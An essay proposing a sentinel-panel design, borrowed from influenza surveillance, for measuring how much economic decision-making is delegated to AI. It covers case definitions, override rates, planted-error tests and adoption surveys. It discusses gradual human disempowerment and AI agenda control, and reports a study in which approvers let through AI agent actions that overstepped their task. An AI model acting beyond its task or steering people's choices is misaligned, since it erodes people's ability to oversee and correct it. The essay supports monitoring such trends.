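# Sentinel surveillance as a design for tracking AI delegation

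## Sentinel surveillance and the handing of decisions to AI

Sentinel surveillance tracks something across a large population by watching a small part of it closely and repeatedly. Its best-known use is for influenza. In Spain, more than 800 general practitioners and paediatricians report every week how many of their patients have influenza-like illness, meaning symptoms that fit a written description of flu. They also swab the first two such patients each week so that a laboratory can check how much of the illness is influenza. The National Centre of Epidemiology uses the reports to track the national epidemic week by week. Together these doctors look after about a million people, 2.2 percent of the population of the 17 regions that take part. *Estimating the burden of seasonal influenza in Spain* (Oliva, Delgado‐Sanz and colleagues, 2017) puts the national total at an average of 866,868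 cases of influenza-like illness a year over six winters, about 55 percent of them true influenza. This total is an estimate scaled up from the cases the sentinel doctors saw, perhaps 19,000 in a typical winter.

The same design could in principle track how economic decisions pass from people to AI systems. A fixed set of economic sectors, and of firms within them, would represent the economy as the Spanish practices represent Spain. Such a set, called a sentinel panel, is so far only a proposal for AI.

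A sentinel is a site, animal, species or sector that people watch closely because they expect its condition to reveal that of a larger population, called the target population. The canary that miners took underground is a familiar example. The target population might be everyone in Spain when doctors track flu, or the whole economy when researchers track a panel of sectors. Ecologists similarly use indicator species, whose presence or abundance they read as a sign of an ecosystem's state, though they dispute how much they can infer from it.

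AI delegation means that an AI system makes or carries out a decision without a person first examining it and being able in practice to refuse it. For example, a bank has delegated a loan decision if its software rejects the application and the letter goes out before any employee has looked. If a loan officer reads the software's recommendation, has time to think about it and can overrule it, the bank has not delegated the decision. The delegation rate is the share of a stated class of decisions, such as all of a bank's loan decisions in a year, that are delegated. AI adoption is much broader and includes any use of AI by a firm or a worker. A bank where every employee drafts e-mails with a chatbot has very high adoption but may have a delegation rate of zero.

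### Three jobs for a sentinel

People may want a sentinel to give early warning of an outbreak before it reaches everyone, to track the trend (whether cases are rising or falling and when they peak), or to measure the level (how many people are ill this week). A sentinel that does one of these well can do another poorly, and a little notation shows why.

W(t) is the rate in the whole population at time t, and S(t) is the rate among the sentinels. A panel used to estimate the level should have S(t) = W(t). A panel used to give warning should have S(t) = W(t + L), where L is the lead time, the interval between the sentinel's signal and the same event in the target population. While the rate is climbing, W(t + L) is larger than W(t), so the raw sentinel reading cannot equal both unless L is zero. Following a trend is less demanding, because S can be wrong by a large factor as long as that factor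 stays constant. One panel could still do all three jobs, but someone would have to find the right correction for each.

Research on disease in networks supports this. *Network-thinking to optimize surveillance and control of crop parasites. A review* (2023) describes a comparison in which infection peaked at almost the same level among randomly chosen sentinels as in the entire population. But the sentinels gave almost no warning, because a random sample is typical of the population and so reached 1 percent infection at the same time as everyone else.

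"Good at warning" can mean several things. Holme (2018), in *Objective measures for sentinel surveillance in network epidemiology*, simulated outbreaks on networks of human contacts and scored each person as a possible sentinel on how soon an infection reached them, how often it reached them at all, and how long it took until the outbreak was either detected or over. Under some conditions the three scores ranked the same people very differently. For example, a person who is infected early in the outbreaks that reach them may not be infected at all in many others.

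Sentinel data can track a trend well and still be far off on its level. In *The Validity of Self-Initiated, Event-Driven Infectious Disease Reporting in General Population Cohorts*, Merk, Kühlmann-Berenzon and colleagues (2013) asked a sample of Stockholm County residents to report their own colds and fevers by web or telephone, then compared the resulting flu curve with the one from Sweden's sentinel doctors. The shapes agreed, with correlations of 0.76 in 2008 and 0.88 in 2009 and no time shift. But when European officials used the doctors' data to estimate the share of the population ill each week, the result was almost ten times lower than the residents' own reports. The two systems measured different things, since many people with flu never see a doctor. The residents' figure was also too low, because they had failed to report 60 percent of the episodes they acknowledged in follow-up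 questionnaires. That percentage was the same in both years, which is why the curve kept its shape.

Level estimates can also look more exact than they are. For the winter of 2010–11, Oliva and colleagues give 860,490 cases, with a 95 percent interval from 858,673 to 862,310. That is the margin expected from chance if every case had been counted. It leaves out the error from observing only 2.2 percent of the population, and any difference between the sentinel doctors' patients and everybody else's.

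A sentinel network can track one quantity well and a related one poorly. During the COVID-19 pandemic, several Latin American countries tried to record every case while their flu sentinels kept running, and Redondo-Bravo, Zureick and colleagues (2025) compared the two systems in *A Comparative Analysis of Universal and Sentinel Surveillance Data*. In Argentina, the correlation between sentinel and national figures was 0.98 for cases but 0.41 for deaths. The sentinel death figures also ran five weeks behind the national ones, so they gave no early warning. Only 3 of Argentina's 410 hospitals belonged to the sentinel network, compared with 57 of its 616 outpatient clinics.

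### What has to hold

Whether a sentinel panel can do any of this for AI delegation depends on three conditions.

Shared exposure means that the same cause reaches the sentinel and the target population by comparable routes. Influenza nearly meets this condition on its own, because the same virus infects a sentinel doctor's patients and people in the next town. For delegation, the cause would be some mixture of capable software, falling prices and competitive pressure, and it is unclear whether that mixture reaches a law firm the same way it reaches a warehouse.

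A government needs to know the lead time at least roughly, because a signal that might come either six months or fifteen years before the event is of very little use for planning.

Representativeness is how closely the sentinels' level or trend matches that of the target population, after any stated correction. Spain requires each regional network to cover more than 1 percent of the population and resemble it in age, sex and degree of urbanisation. Other countries have had to use whatever sites were available. All three clinics in *Burden and seasonality of medically attended influenza like illness (ILI) in Ethiopia* were in the capital, Addis Ababa, though a separate programme followed severe cases at five hospitals around the country. The United States relies on volunteers recruited by each state, and *Differences in Regional Patterns of Influenza Activity Across Surveillance Systems* notes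 that some parts of the population are over-represented and others under-represented.

Early warning depends mostly on shared exposure and lead time, while estimating the level of delegation depends mostly on representativeness. A perfectly representative panel with no lead time would still be useful for measuring that level, but it would not provide early warning.

### Why anyone would track delegation

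*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) gives one reason to want an alarm. It argues that people could lose control without AI systems suddenly seizing power, which is the event most warnings about AI and human control describe.

Kulveit and colleagues begin by observing that economies, states and cultures broadly deliver what people want, for two reasons. People steer these systems on purpose, by voting or by choosing what to buy, and the systems cannot run without people. A government that needs taxpayers, clerks and soldiers has a motive to keep them educated and reasonably content, and the soldiers can refuse an order. Firms pay wages because they need workers, and those wages make workers into customers whose wishes count. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them tended to disappear with those communities. Kulveit and colleagues say this dependence on people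 is easy to overlook because nobody has ever seen a society without it.

If AI systems come to do the work and the thinking more cheaply, institutions will need people less, and people will also lose influence as consumers and voters. Consumers without wages have little to spend, and a state that can run without its citizens has less reason to heed their votes. Competition drives the process, because a firm that insists on human oversight loses ground to one that does not, and governments face similar pressure from rival states. Companies that profit from replacing people can also spend the money on shaping law and opinion. In the end, people can no longer command resources or influence outcomes in any meaningful way, possibly permanently, even though no AI system ever set out to take power.

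The argument is mostly theoretical. The closest it has to a historical test is the rentier state, a government that lives on oil or similar revenue and can listen to its citizens less because it depends less on their taxes. This example is suggestive, but it shows at most part of the mechanism, because even an oil state needs people to staff its police and ministries.

A serious objection is that people would notice and respond. *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that a slow problem, unlike a coup, leaves time to understand it as it unfolds. It concludes that much of the work can wait, because people will then be able to respond better than anyone could today, with powerful AI to help. Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that in the gradual scenarios all the feedback makes matters worse and society slides towards catastrophe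 without meaningful opposition, whereas the history of technology is full of movements, conflicts and reversals.

Kulveit and colleagues anticipate a similar objection, and reply that people may notice the problem and still fail to fix it, because a remedy in one system can shift the problem to another. For example, if the state taxes AI profits and pays everyone an income, household finances recover, but citizens now depend on a state that no longer depends on them. They add that the early stages may not look like trouble. Output could grow fast and people could get richer in absolute terms while their share in economic decisions shrinks.

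This gives reasons why resistance could fail but does not show that it would, and Jedlička's expectation of a fight seems at least as plausible as a gradual handover without one. But the objection depends on somebody being able to see a gradual change as it emerges, because people cannot respond to it otherwise, and growth figures would not show it. Both sides therefore have a use for measurement. Kulveit and colleagues want someone to track, among other quantities, the share of major corporate decisions that AI systems mainly make and the amount of money that AI systems spend unsupervised.

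The policy researcher Benjamin Boudreaux makes a similar case in RAND's *Will We Know If AI Takes Over?* (2026). He argues that each decision to delegate may be sensible on its own, but millions of them together leave no human deciding anything, so the trend matters more than any one case. He would track how often people overrule an AI recommendation, how much time they have to decide, and how wide the AI's authority is. He adds that a trend noticed late would be hard to reverse, because people lose the skill for decisions they have stopped making, and organisations that have built AI into their procedures find it expensive to remove. His group is still developing the "agency audits" that would put these measurements into practice. A delegation rate would miss one of the dangers he describes, in which an AI system picks the options from which a person then freely chooses.

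People have always delegated, and *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) places the danger in the permanent loss of any realistic means to revise the arrangement. According to the rough notes, refusing to hand decisions to a competent and well-aligned AI, one that reliably serves people's interests, could even be a grave mistake. A high delegation rate is therefore not harmful in itself, but it is a sign of how much would have to be undone if people wanted to change course.

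### The proposal and the main doubt

The case for a sentinel panel depends on the expectation that some sectors will delegate decisions to AI before others. In January 2025 Kulveit and colleagues named product recommendation, trading and logistics as areas that had already handed some choices to automated systems, while individual people still guided most economic activity. If other sectors later follow for the same reasons, monitoring the early ones would show what is coming and how fast. As a hypothetical example, if the delegation rate in the panel passes 30 percent in 2028, and the whole economy usually reaches that level four years after the panel, a government has until 2032 to write rules or to make sure that enough people still know how to do the work.

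Sentinel surveillance also lets investigators examine a few sites far more thoroughly than they could examine all of them, as the Spanish swabs illustrate. In a few hundred firms, they might read decision logs and check whether the employees who nominally review the software ever overrule it.

Nobody has watched an economy go through this, so the word "usually" in the invented example has no evidence behind it. The other sectors might follow the early ones after four years, after twenty, or never. A sector may delegate early because its decisions are unusual in being very numerous, quick, already in digital form and easy to reverse. Decisions about surgery or a prison sentence have few of those features. If so, the property that makes a sector early also makes it a poor guide to the others, and watching it more closely will not help. Kulveit and colleagues' examples fit this reading as well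 as the hopeful one, in which early sectors show where the others are heading. A panel of trading and logistics firms might have given a high reading in 2025, when people still mostly ran the economy, and that reading alone could not have shown whether other sectors would follow. A panel could also give too low a reading if delegation took off first in a sector that its designers had left out.

Argentina, Chile and Mexico could partly answer this kind of doubt about influenza sentinels by comparing their sentinel figures with an attempt to record every case. Some of the figures matched poorly. In Chile, the correlation for outpatient cases was 0.09 over five months of 2022. The design is untested for AI delegation, and no one has yet validated a panel of sectors against the whole economy.

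## Defining delegation so that it can be counted

Counts from 800 doctors can be added together only if every doctor counts the same thing. Flu networks therefore use a case definition, a written rule that decides what counts as a case. The World Health Organization (WHO), in its *Global Epidemiological Surveillance Standards for Influenza* (2013), defines influenza-like illness as an acute respiratory infection with a measured fever of at least 38°C and a cough, beginning within the last ten days. This rule misses some people with flu, because their temperature never reaches 38°C, and includes many people whose fever and cough come from another infection. Its sensitivity is the share of people with flu it catches, and its specificity is the share of people without flu it leaves out.

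Wesley, Tinoco and colleagues (2021) measured both in *Performance of Symptom-Based Case Definitions to Identify Influenza Virus Infection*. They contacted 11,277 pregnant women in India, Peru and Thailand twice a week during the flu season and collected swabs from those who fell ill. Laboratories found influenza in 310 of 5,444 illnesses. WHO's rule had a sensitivity of 16 percent and a specificity of 98 percent, so it identified about 50 of the 310 flu cases and wrongly counted about 100 of the other 5,134 illnesses. A looser rule, which required only one of fever, chills, cough or muscle pain, identified 95 percent of the flu cases but wrongly counted roughly 3,800 other illnesses.

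The strict rule suits WHO, which mainly wants to follow trends. Someone estimating how many people had flu would prefer a rule that misses fewer cases. But a strict rule follows the trend only if it misses about the same share of cases every year. *Diagnostic Significance of Influenza Symptoms and Signs, and Their Variation by Type/Subtype* found that the rule's sensitivity among outpatients in Novi Sad was 11 percent in one winter and 28 percent in the next. With the same amount of flu in both winters, the second count would have been about two and a half times the first. The rule's accuracy also varies between groups. In rural Senegal, *Performance of case definitions and clinical predictors for influenza surveillance* puts its specificity at 36 percent for children under two and above 65 percent for adults. A definition of delegation that works in banks could likewise work poorly in hospitals.

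Small changes of wording matter too. *Revision of clinical case definitions* (Fitzner, Qasmieh and colleagues, 2017) describes how WHO rewrote its 1999 case definition in 2011. WHO changed "above 38°C" to "38°C or above" because clinicians round down, and dropped "in the absence of another diagnosis" because the phrase had excluded people with asthma. Changes like these can cause a jump in the data, as can rewording a survey question such as the US Census Bureau's on firms' use of AI. A delegation panel would have to revise its definition as AI changes, but could protect the trend by running the old and new versions side by side for a year.

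### A case definition for delegation

AI delegation has no agreed case definition. One possible definition would count a decision as a case if it settles a matter on a list fixed in advance, if an AI system chose or carried out the outcome, and if nobody with the practical power to refuse that particular decision examined it before it took effect.

The list is there because of AI agents, programs that carry out a task in many steps by operating other software. An agent might take hundreds of small actions to process one loan application, and *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) accepts that people cannot approve each action in chains this long. If the panel counted every action, they would dominate the statistics, so it would count the outcome of the application.

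The panel also has to define "AI system." Suppose a lender has used a statistical credit score for decades. If the score counts as AI, the delegation rate for lending starts high. If it doesn't, the rate starts near zero and jumps when the lender replaces the score with a newer model. Either definition is defensible, but the panel has to use the same one throughout. It could also record the type of system so that others can recalculate the rate under a different definition.

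Human involvement is the hardest part to define. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes three common arrangements. If a person approves each action beforehand, the decision is not a case, provided the person examines it. If a person reviews the result only after it has taken effect, the decision is a case. If the agent works alone but passes difficult matters to a person, only the decisions it settles itself are cases. Someone who approves 200 refusals with one click, without opening any, has delegated all 200. Writing the policy, watching the totals, hearing appeals and holding an off switch all give people influence, but none involves examining the decision before it takes effect.

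The denominator is every decision of the listed kind that the firm made in the period, including those made without AI. *READY or Not* (2026) uses a narrower measure called coverage, the share of an agent's work that the firm accepts without human review. If a bank gives its agent 100 of 1,000 applications and reviews 10 of those 100, coverage is 90 percent but the delegation rate is 9 percent.

A delegation rate can also rise because AI makes it practical to make additional decisions. For example, a bank whose staff review 1,000 credit limits a year might let software make 9,000 extra reviews. The rate would go from zero to 90 percent, although staff would still do as many reviews as before. Publishing the number of human decisions alongside the rate would show this.

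### Suspected, probable and confirmed

Epidemiologists often sort cases by the strength of the evidence, and a delegation panel could do the same. The table applies three invented tiers to one refused loan and one code change. In software, an engineer or an agent proposes a change, and someone then merges it into the shared program.

| Tier | Evidence | Refused loan | Code change |
|---|---|---|---|
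| Suspected | Documents or settings let the AI system settle such matters alone, or nobody can produce a record of review | Bank procedures allow the software to refuse small loans | Settings allow the agent to merge its own changes |
| Probable | The log has no approval before the decision took effect, or one too quick to involve reading | An officer clicked "confirm" after four seconds without opening the file | An engineer approved 900 changed lines in ten seconds |
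| Confirmed | An outside auditor establishes that nobody reviewed it, or the reviewer fails a test with planted errors | The officer also passed 17 of 20 test files with false incomes | The engineer also passed most of the faulty changes planted as a test |

Planting errors tests the reviewer rather than a single decision, so a failure would apply to everything that person approved in that period.

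The code example also shows that delegation differs from authorship. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* describes human review as the constraint on Anthropic's output, which suggests that people still read the code. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026) cites the payments company Stripe, which reports merging more than 1,300 agent-produced, human-reviewed changes each week. How many of these changes count as cases depends on what the reviewers do. The paper classes proposing a change as reversible, merging it as semi-reversible and deploying it to live systems as irreversible, so it makes sense to count cases when changes are merged or deployed.

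Counting only confirmed cases would give a rate that is too low and that rises whenever auditors work harder. Spain's flu network handles a similar problem by swabbing some patients and applying the result to the rest. If 400 of a firm's 1,000 decisions are at least suspected cases of delegation, and auditors confirm 30 of 50 drawn at random from the 400, the estimate is 240 cases, or 24 percent of all decisions. This estimate would still miss any delegation that nobody suspected.

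### One number for the economy

The quantity that the panel is meant to estimate is a weighted average:

D = Σ wᵢdᵢ

Here dᵢ is the delegation rate in sector i, wᵢ is its weight, and the weights sum to one. The choice of weights can matter as much as the rates. In this invented economy of three sectors, a sector's value added is the worth of what it produces minus what it buys from others.

| Sector | Delegation rate | Weight by employment | Weight by value added | Weight by consequence |
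|---|---|---|---|---|
| Finance | 60% | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.10 |
| Logistics | 30% | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Health care | 5% | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.80 |
| **D** | | **20.5%** | **37.5%** | **13%** |

An alarm set to sound when D reaches 30 percent would already have sounded under one set of weights, while D would still be far below 30 percent under the others. The weights also affect how much D rises when delegation grows in one sector. If health care goes from 5 to 25 percent, D rises by 10 points with employment weights, 6 with value-added weights and 16 with consequence weights. If finance goes from 60 to 80 percent, D rises by 2, 10 and 2 points, respectively.

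If statisticians update employment weights every year, D can fall when AI replaces workers. Suppose finance replaces half its staff with AI while the delegation rates stay the same. Finance's weight falls to about 0.05, and D drops from 20.5 to 18.4 percent even though people are doing less of the work. Fixing the weights at a base year avoids this, but they slowly go out of date.

Weighting decisions by consequence best fits the reason for tracking delegation, but somebody has to decide how much each kind of decision matters. Hsu and colleagues arrange agents' actions in twelve classes, from reading a file, through moving funds, to creating further agents. This gives a rough order of risk, but it doesn't show how many routine e-mails equal one irreversible payment. Publishing D under several sets of weights seems better than using a single set, which would hide that judgement.

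The rates are mostly unknown. In *The Agentic Economy*, Gondauri and Batiashvili (2026) note that harmonised global data on delegated tasks and human override do not yet exist, and they instead measure preconditions such as AI adoption and investment.

### Autonomy scales

Another approach is to grade the systems that make decisions instead of counting the decisions. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces such grading to a ten-level scale that Sheridan and Verplank devised for operating undersea equipment remotely. In 2000, Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens refined it by separating four things a machine can take over: gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. A system that reads medical scans might do all of the analysis but choose no action. On their scale, the computer at level 5 acts if a person approves, and at level 6 it acts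 unless a person vetoes it in time, so the decision is delegated if nobody looks before the time runs out.

Recent scales for AI agents are shorter. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels by the user's role as operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. It treats autonomy as the designer's choice, separate from capability, since a very capable agent can still ask before every step. This distinction is useful for a panel because better AI does not by itself mean more delegation.

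The levels do not convert easily into a delegation rate. They are ranks, so averaging a 2 and a 4 has no clear meaning, and different scales use the same words differently. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) compares two scales, one in which "consultant" is level 2 and describes the AI, and another in which it is level 3 and describes the user. An agent may also settle routine matters alone and hand off the rest, so a single level hides the split that the panel is meant to count.

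Another weakness of scales based on design is that a system may require approval that nobody takes seriously. Hsu and colleagues try to correct for this in their five-tier scale, which runs from T0 to T4. At T2, a person approves every material action, as with an agent that fills in a loan application but pauses before each entry into the bank's system. At T3, the agent handles the whole task and asks for help only when it is uncertain or meets a hazard defined in advance. If the logs show that people approve an agent's actions reflexively, Hsu and colleagues class it as T3, whatever its settings require.

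### Override rates and planted errors

The evidence for such a correction could come from the override rate, the share of AI proposals that people reject or change, which Boudreaux wants to track in the RAND interview. Let e be the share of proposals that are wrong, c the share of wrong ones that the reviewer catches, and f the share of correct ones that the reviewer overturns. The override rate is then

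o = ec + (1 − e)f.

Suppose reviewers never overturn a correct proposal, so f is zero. If the AI is wrong 3 percent of the time and reviewers catch every error, the override rate o is 3 percent. If the AI is wrong 30 percent of the time and reviewers catch one error in ten, o is also 3 percent. The same override rate can therefore result from careful review of a good system or careless review of a bad one.

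Approvals and interruptions are both hard to interpret as measures of delegation. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, users approve 97 percent of the programming agent's requests for permission. In the announcement, which defends asking users less often, Anthropic presents this rate as a sign that review can become habitual, but also grants that most requests are probably safe and routine. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic’s Claude Code* describes experienced users who approve fewer individual steps but interrupt more often, so interruptions can rise along with delegation.

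Planting errors measures c directly. Hsu and colleagues suggest periodically inserting materially wrong proposals, recording whether the reviewer catches them, and intercepting them before they do harm. An experiment on permission prompts gives an idea of what such tests might find. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), participants who had to approve the agent's actions allowed 96 of 238 requests for actions that overstepped its task, or 40 percent. They were study volunteers, so the figure does not carry over to loan officers, but it shows that an approval step can let many such actions through.

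The test needs a fair number of errors. If a reviewer catches 12 of 20, the true catch rate could plausibly be anywhere from 39 to 78 percent, while 120 of 200 narrows the range to between 53 and 67 percent. The test also needs a comparison, because an error the reviewer misses may have been hard to spot. One could give the same files to an experienced colleague with plenty of time and count the errors that person finds.

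*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* proposes the same kind of test, and a commenter there points out that it favours failures that testers expect and can easily stage. The test also overlooks institutions. An employee may notice that a refusal is wrong but let it pass for fear of liability, or report it and wait a month for an answer. In both cases c looks healthy, but nobody could reject the decision in practice. Auditors would have to check whether the outcome changed for some of the errors that reviewers caught.

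### Counting who can decide

Moon and Boudreaux (2026), in *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, measure the power to decide rather than the number of decisions. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make choices. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle the outcome by agreeing, and minimal if removing any one member would end that power. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how small the minimal ones are, and whether their members are people or AI systems.

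In a credit committee of three officers who decide by majority, any two officers form a minimal coalition, so there are three such pairs, all human. If an AI system with a vote replaces one officer, the minimal size is still two, but only one of the three pairs is all human. If the bank then lets the AI decide alone, the minimal coalition has one member, the AI.

Moon and Boudreaux identify three ways people lose agency. People may drop out of decision-making roles (disenfranchisement), AI systems may gain decision-making power (AI enfranchisement), or AI may shape which options reach the people who decide (agenda control). The end state in their model is a single minimal coalition that is decisive for every choice. A human dictator would also fit that description, so it matters who the coalition's members are.

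The coalition metrics suit boards and ministries, where a few large decisions matter and the rules for making them are written down. They could also detect agenda control if investigators apply them to the choice of the shortlist as well as to the final vote. Their weakness is that they measure formal power, which can differ from actual behaviour. If the two remaining officers always vote with the AI, they still count as a decisive human pair, and only something like a planted-error test would show that they have stopped making their own decisions.

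### Delegating without losing control

*A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* argues that many proposed measures do not distinguish AI use that empowers people from use that disempowers them. If everyone has AI write their code, they may just be getting more done. The same objection applies to D, although D is narrower than adoption. A shopkeeper who lets software reorder stock every night has delegated those decisions, but she can change its instructions, check the shelves and go back to ordering by hand.

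The main difference between her and someone who has lost control is whether she could reverse the arrangement. Part of this is being able to reverse individual decisions, some of which are easier to undo than others. A bank can lift a mistaken block on a card far more easily than it can recover a payment. Reversing the delegation itself is harder. Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would require them to keep the necessary expertise and institutional knowledge. A panel could test this with a drill. Suppose two lenders each delegate 80 percent of their decisions, and both switch off the software for a week. If one lender's staff process 70 percent of the usual applications with no more errors than before, and the other's process 5 percent, the lenders have very different amounts of control despite having the same delegation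 rate.

Investigators could also test whether people can still steer the system. They might ask managers to predict what the software will do with a set of cases, then change its instructions and see whether the outcomes change as the managers intended. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests interviews and self-reports too, but these seem weaker, since Boudreaux warns that losing agency might feel like convenience or relief.

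Even a good drill tests only what one firm is able to do. A lender might be able to return to human decisions but never do it because its competitors would undercut it. If every lender is in that position, each could pass the drill even though the industry has no realistic way to return to human decisions. Measuring that would take evidence about costs and competition, such as how much more a loan costs when a person decides it and whether any firm has gone back and stayed in business.

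## What existing AI surveys and usage data record

Several organisations regularly survey firms or workers about AI, and AI companies publish figures from their own logs. Nearly all of this data measures AI adoption. The designers of a panel on AI delegation could use it to learn whether a bank uses AI, but not whether anyone opens the applicant's file before the software refuses a loan.

### The main surveys

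The largest source is the US Census Bureau's Business Trends and Outlook Survey (BTOS). According to the Bureau's *Business Trends and Outlook Survey Methodology* (2026), it draws about 1.2 million businesses a year and divides them into six groups. It contacts one group of about 200,000 every two weeks, so each business is contacted every twelve weeks. The Bureau asks whether the business used AI in any of its functions in the last two weeks, and whether it expects to within six months. In the two weeks to 1 November 2026, 25.0 percent of businesses with employees reported using AI, up from 17.3 percent a year earlier, according to *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a record of the survey by the consultancy Kent Applied.

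BTOS collects data as regularly as a flu surveillance network but has no fixed sites. The Bureau replaces the entire sample every year and then leaves those businesses out for at least another year, so researchers can't use the survey to follow one firm from its first chatbot to decisions made without review. Participation is also voluntary. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026) reports that about 10 percent of businesses, some 117,000, responded over the winter of 2025–26. The Bureau adjusts for uneven response by state, sector and size, but this doesn't correct the bias if, among small retailers in Ohio, for example, the ones that use AI are also more willing to fill in an online form.

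The question about the next six months has worked fairly well as a forecast. TechInformed, a trade publication, describes a US Bureau of Economic Analysis paper that compared expected with actual use. In late 2025, just over 20 percent of businesses expected to be using AI within six months, and just over 21 percent were doing so in the second quarter of 2026. Forecasts made in 2023 had been too high. However, these totals could match even if many firms that planned to use AI never did and others started without planning to.

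The Real-Time Population Survey relies on workers' own reports of their AI use. Every quarter since August 2024, its organisers have asked Americans, "Do you use Generative AI for your job?" They define generative AI as AI that creates text, images, audio or video in response to prompts, and they usually receive 5,000 to 6,000 responses. In November 2025, 41 percent answered yes. Equitable Growth's *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, a later summary by the same researchers, puts the share at 45 percent.

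The Survey of Business Uncertainty goes to senior executives instead. The Federal Reserve Bank of Atlanta runs it every month, but by April 2026 it had included the AI questions only once, in November 2025, when 1,032 executives replied. Firms using AI employed an estimated 78 percent of the workforce. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) extended the approach to nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia, and found that 69 percent of firms used AI. The October 2026 revision covers seven countries and gives 78 percent, according to *Парадоксът на 2026*, an article in the Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa. The match with the earlier American figure is a coincidence, because the two cover different countries and dates.

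Eurostat, the European Union's statistical office, surveys enterprises with at least ten employees once a year and asks which of several AI technologies they use. About 20 percent used at least one in 2025. That figure isn't comparable with BTOS, because Eurostat's survey would exclude the 57 percent of American firms that have fewer than five employees. Yearly results are also slow for an early-warning system. The Census Bureau normally publishes BTOS results 26 times a year.

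Spending records avoid questionnaires, so they rely less on people correctly remembering what software they used over the past two weeks. Ramp, which provides corporate payment cards, checks whether its business customers pay AI companies. FRED Blog's *Which businesses are using AI technology?* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, reports that more than half did in September 2026. But Ramp's customers are not a random sample of businesses, and its index leaves out free tools, AI features inside other software, and how much customers use what they buy.

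### Why estimates for late 2025 ran from 18 to 78 percent

At the end of 2025, the AI adoption rate was 18 percent in BTOS, 41 percent in the Real-Time Population Survey and 78 percent in the Survey of Business Uncertainty. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen 2026), a Federal Reserve note, attributes most of the gap to what each survey counts. BTOS counts firms, the Real-Time Population Survey counts workers, and the Survey of Business Uncertainty weights firms by their number of employees.

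Measured AI adoption can vary greatly depending on whether a survey counts firms, weights them by employment, or counts workers who use AI. Firms with at least 250 employees make up 0.9 percent of American firms but employ 56 percent of the workers. If all of these firms used AI and no smaller firm did, the adoption rate would be 0.9 percent by number of firms and 56 percent when weighted by employment. If a quarter of the staff in the large firms used AI themselves, a survey of workers would give 14 percent.

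Census Bureau figures suggest that weighting explains only part of the gap, though. The working paper *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* (2026) weights the BTOS answers by employment, which raises the rate from 18 to 32 percent. That accounts for 14 of the 60 percentage points between the lowest and highest estimates. The survey with the highest estimate, 78 percent, is also weighted by employment.

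Some of the remaining difference probably comes from the questions. The Bureau asks one yes-or-no question about the last two weeks. The Atlanta Fed gives executives a list of seven technologies, including robotics, autonomous vehicles and data processing with machine learning. A factory manager who wouldn't describe a welding robot as AI may well tick "robotics". The Atlanta Fed's figure falls to 54 percent when it is limited to large language models, the technology behind chatbots.

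Survey results also depend on who answers. About one in ten BTOS respondents in late 2025 did not know whether their business used AI. Executives may know more, though Allen notes that they may also feel pressure to report using it. The Economic Innovation Group (EIG 2026) points out that workers may not recognise AI inside specialised software, and so may answer no even if they use it every day. Even within BTOS, 18 percent of businesses reported using AI in a business function, but 23 percent reported that their workers used it for tasks, so some employees evidently use AI in firms that have not formally adopted it.

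None of these rates measures how much work AI does. In November 2025, 41 percent of workers used generative AI for their jobs, but only 12 percent had used it daily in the previous week. Yotzov and colleagues found that executives used AI for an average of an hour and a half a week. *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes adoption as "widespread but shallow" because, in most of the occupations and tasks studied, fewer than half of workers use generative AI.

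Adoption rates are also a limited proxy for delegation because they have a ceiling. A firm where one manager uses a chatbot to write letters already counts as a full adopter. If the firm later lets software settle every customer complaint, its entry in the data doesn't change. By late 2025, firms employing more than three-quarters of the workforce already counted as adopters, according to the Atlanta Fed's figures.

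### How new wording changed the figures

The Census Bureau originally asked whether a business had used AI "in producing goods or services". In November 2025 it began asking about use "in any of its business functions". The reported rate rose from 10 percent in September to 17.3 percent. Nathan Goldschlag of the Economic Innovation Group lists uses that the old wording left out, such as writing marketing material and organising tax information.

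The new wording raised the rate by a larger proportion in some industries than in others. Of the five industries Allen compares, professional services, which includes lawyers, accountants, consultants and engineers, had the smallest proportional increase, 47 percent, from about 23 to 33 percent of firms. Manufacturing had the largest, 159 percent, from about 5 to 12 percent. A likely reason is that a consultant who uses AI to write a client's report is using it to produce the service and would have answered yes to either question, while a furniture maker who uses it for advertising would have answered yes only to the new one. The AI supplement, a set of extra questions that the Bureau added to BTOS that winter, supports this explanation. Among businesses using AI, 52 percent used it in sales and marketing, while production was one of the least common uses.

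Some of the rise must have been real growth, because a government shutdown stopped the survey for six weeks and no survey period included both questions. But growth can account for only a little of it. The rate had been rising by about a third of a percentage point a month under the old wording, so two months of growth would add less than one of the seven points.

The new wording also made it impossible to settle a disagreement about the trend. Mint's *Investors expect AI use to soar. That's not happening*, published in late 2025, used the old question to estimate that the employment-weighted rate had fallen by one percentage point to 11 percent, with a sharp drop at the largest businesses. In the same period, the Real-Time Population Survey recorded its fastest growth yet in AI use at work, so the two sources disagreed about direction as well as level. Under the new question, the rate at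 businesses with at least 250 employees rose from around 30 percent in early 2026 to 40.7 percent in October, according to averages that the programmer Willison (2026) calculated in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*. The earlier dip may have been brief or peculiar to the old question, but nobody can check because the Bureau had stopped asking that question.

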